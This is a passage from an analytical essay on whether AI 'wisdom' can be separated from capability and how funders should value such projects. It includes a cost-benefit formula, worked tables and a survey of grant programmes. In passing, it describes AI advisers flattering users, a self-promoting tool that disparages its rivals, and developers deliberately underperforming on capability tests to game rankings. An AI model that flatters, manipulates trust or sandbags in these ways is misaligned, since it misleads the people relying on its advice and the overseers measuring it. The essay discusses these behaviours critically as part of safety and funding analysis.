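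Goldhaber sees two ways the plan could fail besides developers training away their systems' concerns about AI. First, the systems might flatter their users instead of serving them. He would like an adviser to behave more like a doctor, who looks after a patient's health even against the patient's wishes and also has duties to public health. Second, groups might split, with some listening to cautious systems while others follow bolder ones and race ahead.

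Fragmentation can prevent a pause even when most people are cautious. Suppose six companies play the pausing game described earlier, and pausing is better than racing only if all six do it. To choose pausing, each company still needs to be more than two-thirds sure that all the others will pause. If each follows cautious advice with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest, the chance that the other five all pause is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so racing is the better choice for each company. If all six relied on the same method of reasoning and knew it, they would tend to make the same decision, and that chance could rise well above two-thirds.

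Goldhaber therefore wants to bring different models and people together in what he calls meta-systems, such as structured debates or new kinds of scientific institution. He is optimistic that these will be easier to steer towards good reasoning than the models, and he adds in a footnote that they are less likely to improve the models' capabilities directly. He also suggests tests of whether a system has the reasoning habits of a trustworthy adviser, and a shared body of knowledge that different systems can reason from and people can inspect. If wisdom and capability can't be trained apart, this is probably his most useful suggestion, because it leaves the models as they are.

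A shared method also spreads its mistakes to everyone who uses it. Suppose a government makes the right choice 70% of the time on both familiar and new questions, while its AI adviser is right 80% of the time on familiar ones and 50% on new ones. If the government always follows the adviser, it will be right 10 percentage points more often on familiar questions but 20 points less often on new ones, which are the reason for wanting wisdom first. An audit helps only if it shows which questions the adviser can be trusted on, because a good overall record could lead the government to follow it on the others too.

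Trust is also hard to withdraw. Forethought worries about "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre early tool becomes popular, recommends itself, disparages its rivals, and stays popular after better tools appear. As a remedy, Forethought proposes open infrastructure with a record that outsiders can inspect when people disagree about which tool to believe. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could focus on publishing evaluations, which may be cheaper than building tools.

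### Time

If a model's wisdom depends entirely on its capability, pausing capability also stops its wisdom from growing, so wisdom cannot catch up. Wisdom could not keep doubling in the models while capability stood still, as it did in the earlier example. Only people and institutions could become wiser during the pause, and they would have to do it without much help from better AI.

Some useful work does take calendar time. Forethought recommends collecting examples of wise decisions and recording how researchers discuss their work, partly because these things happen at human speed and extra AI labour may not speed them up much. Governments also need time to try out advisers, discover their faults and change procedures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting now on the decision-making tools that people will want in wide use during an intelligence explosion. A slower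 explosion would leave more time for all of this.

A pause does little good if nobody uses it. A government might spend the extra year relieved that the danger had passed, and officials who had learned about AI might move to other jobs. Institutions can also lose judgment over time.

The length of the pause needed depends on the problem. Dai thinks that some dangers other than an AI takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause of several decades. For instance, treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, and protecting people from AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy. One reader objected to this way of setting the goal, arguing that if the value of extra time rises with its logarithm, stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty.

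The two views differ on whether partial progress helps. For a government learning to use AI advisers, the logarithm seems about right, because the first few months of practice probably teach the most. Partial progress may help much less with the question of whether AI systems are conscious. If answering it takes thirty years of work, a one-year pause leaves people almost as ignorant as before, although they might learn to postpone decisions that depend on the answer.

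A long pause would also be hard to arrange. Forethought notes that one group can usually speed up a helpful tool without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require many groups to agree. People would need to coordinate before the pause could give them time to get better at coordinating. Trusted advisers might help them reach that first agreement, but then the tools and the trust would have to come before any long pause.

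### The "wisdom explosion"

Chris Leong's "wisdom explosion", from an October 2024 essay, combines several of these routes. Leong argues that wisdom could make it easier to gain more wisdom, because wiser people are better at telling who gives good advice and at noticing which of their own assumptions need questioning. He wants people and AI systems in several organisations to work on this together, partly because wisdom consists of many things and developing it would take more resources than one organisation is likely to have.

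He doesn't think the participants would have to be very wise at the start. It may be enough that they aren't too ideological to escape a mistaken view. They also might not have to end up far wiser than humans. He would feel much better about humanity's chances if groups working on AI safety could plan and coordinate wisely, and persuade others without manipulating them.

Whether such a process takes off depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round of advice and reflection improves a group's judgment by $g$, and each later round adds a fraction $k$ of what the previous one added. If $k$ is below 1, the total improvement is

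$$g + gk + gk^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-k}$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the group's total improvement is twice the first one, and if $k$ is 0.9, it is ten times the first. The gains continue without limit only if $k$ stays at 1 or above. An intelligence explosion has to meet the same condition, but each of its rounds can produce a better model. If a model's wisdom depends on its capability and the group leaves capability alone, every round uses the same model. People would gradually learn what they could from it and $k$ would probably fall, so the total improvement would be worthwhile but limited.

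The assumption also removes much of the appeal of relatively weak models, which Leong hoped to use to start early and limit capability spillover. If wisdom strictly follows capability, a weaker model gives less wise advice, and the people in the group have to make up for it. Leong adds that smaller models may be easier to control, though he calls this plausible but unclear in a note. A group might reasonably accept worse advice from a safer model, as long as its members could recognise the bad advice.

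In the comments that AI Impacts published, the competition's judges said little about the wisdom explosion itself. Leong had originally submitted one long essay, which mainly argued for training AI systems to imitate people whom the developer considers wise. Linh Chi Nguyen was not convinced that this was the best approach. She also said that bullet points often hide gaps in an argument, which she notices when she tries to write the points out in full. The same objection applies to the essay on the wisdom explosion, which consists almost entirely of bullet points and promises fuller arguments elsewhere. Leong concedes that his definition is vague but thinks this is acceptable in early work meant to start a conversation.

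Bradford Saad, another judge, nominated the original entry for a top prize because it weighed several rival proposals and the obstacles to them. Manley's doubts were about the whole field. He came away more optimistic that people could make AI systems wise, but hesitant about whether they should. For AI alignment, he expected more from systems that support human reasoning than from wiser models. His view is a reason not to make wiser models a goal, but it fits the part of Leong's proposal that concerns humans quite well.

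Leong has since become less confident that the spillover would be small. In a later comment, he worried that most wisdom capabilities "might be acceleratory", meaning they would speed up AI development, though he wondered whether this still mattered if AI systems were improving themselves anyway. The worry makes sense even if the models don't change, because a group that became better at planning, coordinating and questioning its assumptions would also be better at AI research if it did any.

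### A weaker premise

None of these routes requires making a model wiser than its capability implies, but separability still matters. A scaffold has to improve judgment more than it improves AI research, and a negotiation tool has to help honest parties more than it helps a clique. To justify funding AI wisdom, it is therefore enough to find a project that improves important decisions more than it increases people's power to do damage.

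This premise is easier to satisfy than the original one, because people can change a tool, an institution or a schedule without knowing how to train wisdom. It could still be false, and researchers can test it with groups of people instead of copies of a model. They could give two groups of officials the same model, give one of those groups a new decision tool as well, and repeat the experiment with two groups of AI researchers. If the tool clearly improved the officials' decisions but barely changed the researchers' progress, it would favour wisdom even though every group used the same model. The officials would have to work on simulated crises, because real ones are rare and take too long to score.

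## What partial separability implies for funding

Even when a project clearly favours wisdom, a funder has to weigh it against other projects. Always choosing the one that separates judgment from capability most cleanly could still waste money, because an AI company might soon have done the same work anyway. The decision also depends on how important the improved judgment is, how long the improvement lasts and how much harm the capability spillover does.

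### A rule for comparing projects

A simple formula combines these considerations:

$$\text{value} = (1 - f)(w \cdot S \cdot L - h \cdot dC)$$

The project's separate contribution, $S$, is the gain in wisdom beyond what the extra capability would have brought anyway. The weight $w$ is the importance of the part of wisdom that improves, and $L$ is the number of years before the default path catches up. The capability spillover is $dC$, and $h$ is the harm each unit of it does. The chance that someone else would do the same work at about the same time without the funder's help is $f$.

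The factor $1 - f$ applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because if the work was going to happen anyway, so was its spillover. A high $f$ therefore makes a project matter less, but it can't make a harmful project good. It's also easy to confuse $f$ with $L$. If ordinary progress will bring the same judgment in a year, $L$ is one year, and a funder who also raises $f$ for that reason counts the same fact twice.

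Suppose a funder can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. The first is project A from the earlier example, now aimed at calibration. The second is meant to improve strategic insight.

| Quantity | Calibration project | Strategy project |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, w | 1 | 5 |
| Separate contribution, S | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Years before the default path catches up, L | 1 | 1 |
| Chance the work happens anyway, f | 0.7 | 0.5 |
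| Capability spillover, dC | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Value if h = 1** | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| **Value if h = 2** | 0.048 | −0.05 |

If $h$ is 1, the calibration project is worth 0.3 × (0.26 − 0.05) = 0.063 and the strategy project is worth 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10. The strategy project is worth more even though its separate contribution is much smaller and its spillover is six times as large. This is because strategic mistakes matter five times as much in this example, and because companies are more likely to pay for calibration themselves. If $f$ were 0.5 for both projects, the calibration project would be worth 0.105, slightly more than the strategy project.

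Doubling the harm reverses the order. The strategy project falls behind once $h$ passes about 1.27 and does more harm than good above 1.67. The calibration project stays worthwhile until $h$ reaches 5.2. A funder who thought $h$ was equally likely to be 1 or 2 should choose calibration, which would be worth 0.056 on average, against 0.025 for strategy.

$h$ is hard to estimate. It is larger when required wisdom rises faster relative to default wisdom, and smaller if a rival would soon have produced the same capability anyway.

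The weight on strategy also depends on how likely the AI systems are to be aligned. Suppose better strategy is worth 8 in aligned systems and does harm worth 7 in misaligned ones. With an 80% chance of alignment, the net weight is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 7 = 5, as in the table. With a 60% chance, the net weight is 2, and the strategy project is worth −0.05 even if $h$ is 1.

The formula leaves out one way that a short-lived project can have lasting value. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden points out that a demonstration or benchmark may persuade AI companies and governments to invest in AI judgment, even if newer models soon make the demonstration obsolete. He is only somewhat convinced, because people may judge AI by how clever it generally seems. He therefore prefers cheap work of this kind that could have a large effect, such as making sure that good forecasting benchmarks always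 exist. A good benchmark can also keep developers working to beat it for a long time.

### Who pays for this work

To estimate $f$, a funder needs to know what others are paying for. Probably the largest recent offer was Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to work mainly on abilities that are economically important and easy to measure. For example, it expected them to stop their research tools from inventing court cases and academic papers, because customers object to such errors. It wanted to fund work on subtler biases, which can make a model's reasoning unreliable without hurting its sales. One of its examples was sycophancy, since mild flattery often pleases users.

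Despite this reasoning, Coefficient Giving expected to fund more projects on forecasting, because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted there. It also predicted that AI would soon match top human forecasters, and thought general models might do so before 2030 without special training. The best AI systems had probably caught up by July 2026, although the leading one was specialised. So $f$ was high and $L$ was short for accuracy on short-term questions. Some of the other work it wanted looks like a better use of money, such as forecasts of what would happen under a given policy, or tools that break a vague question into parts that someone can later score.

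Coefficient Giving also considered whether its grants might accelerate AI capabilities, for example by producing useful training data or giving developers another benchmark to optimize for. It concluded that the net effect was more likely to be positive, partly because the grants were modest. But a modest grant limits the benefit as well as the harm, so its size doesn't help determine which is greater. Coefficient Giving's better reason was that it had favoured tools for understanding and tried to exclude work that would encourage agentic or deceptive abilities.

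Later in February, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds. Even the original budget was less than 1% of the more than $1 billion Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning because it thought such AI could be decisive in averting existential risk. In 2026, FLF's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announced a competition for ways of using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge. FLF argues that good investigations are rare mostly because they take so much time and diligence, and that AI can supply both. One of the competition's test cases was the origin of Covid-19, on which six Bayesian analyses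 of the same evidence had reached results spanning 23 orders of magnitude.

FLF wanted methods that would improve as AI improves and that others could build on. Both requirements should increase $L$, because a method that gets better with each new model stays useful longer than one that the next model replaces. Goldhaber, who used to work at FLF, thought the competition might produce prototypes of the meta-systems he wants for bringing models and people together.

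Other funders have different motives. FIRE (2025), an American free-speech organisation, announced a programme with the Cosmos Institute for open-source projects that build freedom into AI "rather than censorship or control". According to Cosmos Institute's *Fast Grants*, each project has 90 days to produce a working prototype. The projects in Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* could differ greatly in their spillover into AI capability. One trains models to report confidence calibrated to the threshold a decision requires. Another develops a training process that lets a model update its beliefs as new evidence arrives, which would be useful in almost any job if it worked well.

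Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* combines automated forecasting with AI assistants for scientific research. Its goals are to speed up discovery and to help people understand and steer the development of AI. Someone who wants wisdom first would probably fund the forecasting but not the research assistants, because the assistants might also speed up AI research.

EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with one for transformative AI. The new fund concentrates on technical safety and governance, with forecasting as a supporting field. Its grants rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

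| Programme | Total | Typical award |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning | $8–10 million planned | $100,000–$1 million |
| FLF, fellowship | – | $25,000–$50,000 |
| FLF, competition | Over $200,000 awarded | $5,000–$50,000 |
| FIRE and Cosmos Institute, truth-seeking | $1 million, including computing credits | $1,000–$10,000 |
| EA Funds, transformative AI | – | $10,000–$150,000 |

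It's harder to tell how much the AI companies spend, because making a model less sycophantic or better calibrated is part of building it. Their philanthropy may also have other aims. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community organisations, and these grants have little to do with the judgment of AI systems.

The field may not stay this small. *Closing the LTFF*, about the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, describes significant interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. Forethought recommends persuading AI companies, governments and large philanthropists to invest, because the best tools may soon take a lot of computing power to build. A funder should therefore estimate $f$ over a project's full length, since work that nobody else supports today may attract other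 funding within a year.

### The parts compared

The parts of wisdom differ in every term of the formula. The table below adds two narrower targets to the broad parts discussed earlier. Tail forecasting means estimating how extreme an outcome might be, such as the highest plausible number of cases in an epidemic. Auditable shared methods, which outsiders can inspect, give people and different AI advisers what Goldhaber calls a shared foundation for trusting each other's reasoning. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence so far.

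| Part | Separability | Capability spillover | Neglect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | High for correcting stated confidence, uncertain for training | None from correction, perhaps some from training | Low | Strong for correction, limited for training |
| Tail forecasting | Probably moderate | Unmeasured | Fairly high | Moderate, but from older models |
| Strategic insight | Partial at best | Probably large | Moderate | Weak, mostly from games and simulations |
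| Philosophical judgment | Unknown, with no proven method | Depends on the method | High | Very weak, mostly argument |
| Auditable shared methods | High, since the models can stay as they are | Low, unless AI researchers benefit too | High | Weak, mostly argument |

The evidence for separability is strongest for calibration, but companies already have some reason to improve it, and the correction that leaves capability unchanged is a small thing to fund. More ambitious work may spill over more into capability. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI for Epistemics* expects better metacognition to help with both alignment and capabilities.

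Funders may do better to support tail forecasting than ordinary forecasting, because the benchmarks that companies compete on have mostly not tested it. Forethought suggests paying for data infrastructure, including models trained only on text written before a certain date. Researchers could ask a model whose training data ends in 2015 to forecast the following ten years, then score its answers immediately.

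Finnveden warns that keeping later information out of a model's training data is surprisingly difficult, because a newspaper may update an old article in a way that reveals what happened afterwards. One solution is to train a model on documents in chronological order and save copies along the way. But a developer has to choose this method before training starts, and is unlikely to risk it on an expensive model until smaller trials have shown that it does no damage. A funder could pay for those trials now.

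Finnveden doesn't recommend research on how to train models mostly on synthetic data, which other models generate, even though forecasting a century ahead would require it. Such forecasts would need models that know nothing about the past hundred years, and too little older text exists to train them mainly on that. But the training methods would be very useful for AI capabilities, and he expects capability researchers to explore them anyway. In the formula, such research has a large $dC$ and a high $f$.

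There is not yet a proven method for improving philosophical judgment, so a grant would have to support the search for one. Forethought suggests looking for forms of self-play that people have reason to believe would lead towards the truth. It also worries that people might adopt tools for philosophical research before anyone can tell whether they help. A funder could therefore support ways of evaluating these tools before supporting the tools themselves.

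Auditable shared methods may be most valuable if funders pay for them early. According to Forethought, building a good system for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once AI can do most of the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which is also available to people who want to mislead. If a trustworthy system already has many users by then, it will be harder for a misleading one to replace it.

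### Paying for tests first

Because so many entries in the table are uncertain, it may be best to first fund a test of whether some part of wisdom is separable. Suppose the strategy project's separate contribution is equally likely to be 0.20 or zero, so it averages 0.10 as before. If $h$ is 1, the project is worth 0.35 if the contribution is 0.20 and −0.15 if it is zero. A funder who has to guess should choose the project, because it is worth 0.10 on average.

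A test that revealed the answer would let the funder choose the strategy project in the good case and the calibration project in the bad one. The average value would then be (0.35 + 0.063) / 2, or about 0.207, so the test would add 0.107, slightly more than the strategy project was worth by itself. If $h$ is 2, the test adds 0.076, because the funder might learn that a project that looks harmful on average is actually good.

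Real tests are less reliable. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time adds only 0.057 when $h$ is 1. A test may also take too long. If the default path will catch up in a year whatever the funder does, each month of testing shortens the time for which either project is useful. Even a perfect test is then worse than funding the strategy project immediately if it takes more than about four and a half months.

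Even the shortest projects in Coefficient Giving's request would have lasted six months. A test that long would be worth funding mainly if it also guided later grants, which is likely if it tests a general method. Other funders could also use a published result, so a funder that counted only its own benefit would fund too few tests.

It makes sense to start with strategic insight and tail forecasting, where the answer could change a decision. We don't need an experiment to show that correcting a model's stated confidence leaves its answers unchanged, and an experiment on philosophical judgment would first need a promising method. Researchers could run the two-copy experiment on an open model, with special training on irreversible decisions or on the extremes of past epidemics.

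The comparison also requires a good measure of judgment, which is worth funding on its own. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, written in response to a request from Coefficient Giving, would compare AI models' assessments of economics and policy research with more than 100 evaluations by paid human experts. This kind of benchmark shows how closely models match experts, but not whether their judgment can improve separately from their capability. Using the same evaluations before and after a training experiment could help answer that.

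### Conditions on grants

A funder can also learn about separability from projects it would fund anyway, by requiring each one that trains a model to report capability scores from before and after training, along with its results on judgment. Coefficient Giving said it would judge proposals mainly by their chance of success and their potential effect on important decisions. It handled spillover by limiting what it would fund, but before-and-after scores would have shown whether those limits worked.

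The funder or an independent tester should choose the capability benchmarks before the project starts, because a team that chose them afterwards could pick ones whose scores had barely changed. The report should also include a margin of error. If the strategy project's spillover is 0.30, give or take 0.10, the project's value when $h$ is 1 is between 0.05 and 0.15. The calibration project's value of 0.063 falls within that range, so the measurement is too imprecise to show which project is better.

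The grant agreement could also limit spillover to the project's break-even point, where $dC$ equals $wSL/h$. For the strategy project, this limit is 0.50 if $h$ is 1 and 0.25 if $h$ is 2. If an interim test showed spillover above the limit, the funder could stop paying and ask the team not to publish the method. This would partly address a worry that Dai raised in the discussion of *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*. He asked how people can make sure that, if better reasoning can't come without much more capability, this work doesn't succeed before they are ready for it in areas such as alignment.

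For strategy projects, the funder should also require tests of deception and hostile negotiation, which general capability scores can miss. For a tool that leaves the model unchanged, the funder could instead ask for the comparison between officials and AI researchers.

These requirements would be excessive for a prototype that costs $5,000 and takes 90 days, because testing might cost more than the project itself. Several small funders could share a testing service, or reserve the requirements for grants above a certain size. The funders would lose some information, but small teams could still try unusual ideas.

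Publishing the results could also influence developers. Coefficient Giving hoped that public, regularly updated evaluations would make developers compete on sound reasoning. But if a website ranked models by total score, a developer could climb the ranking just by making its model more capable. It would be better to rank models by how far their judgment exceeds what their capability predicts. Developers could still game this ranking by doing badly on the capability tests on purpose, so the website should use scores from outside testers.

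### The case for other safety work

The money could also go to AI safety work unrelated to wisdom. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving invites founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It argues that nobody has taken responsibility for some critical, basic problems, and that until recently AI had no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators or finance's independent auditors. An organisation that investigates AI accidents would be useful whether or not wisdom can be separated from capability.

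The strongest argument for putting alignment first is that wisdom is more valuable when AI systems are more likely to be aligned. In the earlier example, the weight on strategic insight rose from 2 to 5 when the chance of alignment rose from 60% to 80%. Research that made alignment more likely could therefore turn a harmful strategy project into a good one. Such research would also prevent harm directly.

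Some safety research may improve judgment too. Scalable oversight, which Finnveden favours for questions with poor feedback, should also help people get honest work from systems that know more than they do. The difficulty of rewarding good philosophy rather than philosophy that merely looks good is arguably part of a wider problem that also affects advice on economic policy and the review of complicated software. Solving that wider problem might make a separate philosophy programme unnecessary.

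Philosophical mistakes may deserve separate attention if they are harder to undo than other mistakes. A country can usually recover from a bad economic policy, but perhaps not from permanently fixing its values or giving control to AI systems on the basis of a mistaken theory. General oversight methods may also work least well on philosophy, because people agree so little about what a good answer looks like. A project that adapts these methods to philosophical questions could be worth funding even if most of the money goes to general research.

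Wisdom work may also take a long time to have an effect. In AI Impacts' comments on the 2024 essay competition, Linh Chi Nguyen had reservations about highly conceptual work on wisdom because its path to impact is relatively long. This concern applies most to attempts to define wisdom and less to a forecasting tool that an official can use next month.

A wisdom project can also fail if any of the four premises behind it is false. If a funder gives each premise an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. Alignment research has uncertain premises too, so the funder would have to do the same calculation for it before comparing the two. But the separability premise is a particular weakness of the wisdom plan, because hardly anyone has tested it directly.

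The best argument for funding wisdom work is that it receives very little money. Suppose the benefit from each field grows with the logarithm of spending on it, so that a field of importance $k$ with a budget of $x$ produces $k \ln x$. An extra dollar is then worth $k/x$. If other safety work is 20 times as important but already has 50 times the budget, the next dollar does 2.5 times as much good in wisdom work. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if wisdom can't be separated from capability, because then $k$ is close to zero for most projects that try to train wiser models. Still, the argument gives a funder who mainly supports alignment a reason to spend a small share of their budget on finding out whether the two can be separated.

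Money may not be the main constraint for much longer. EA Funds is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that there aren't enough organisations to use it well. In that case, a funder should also ask what the people in a project would otherwise be doing. Funding a philosopher or professional forecaster who would not otherwise work on AI takes very little away from other safety work, but funding an experienced alignment researcher to change fields might take away more than the grant is worth.
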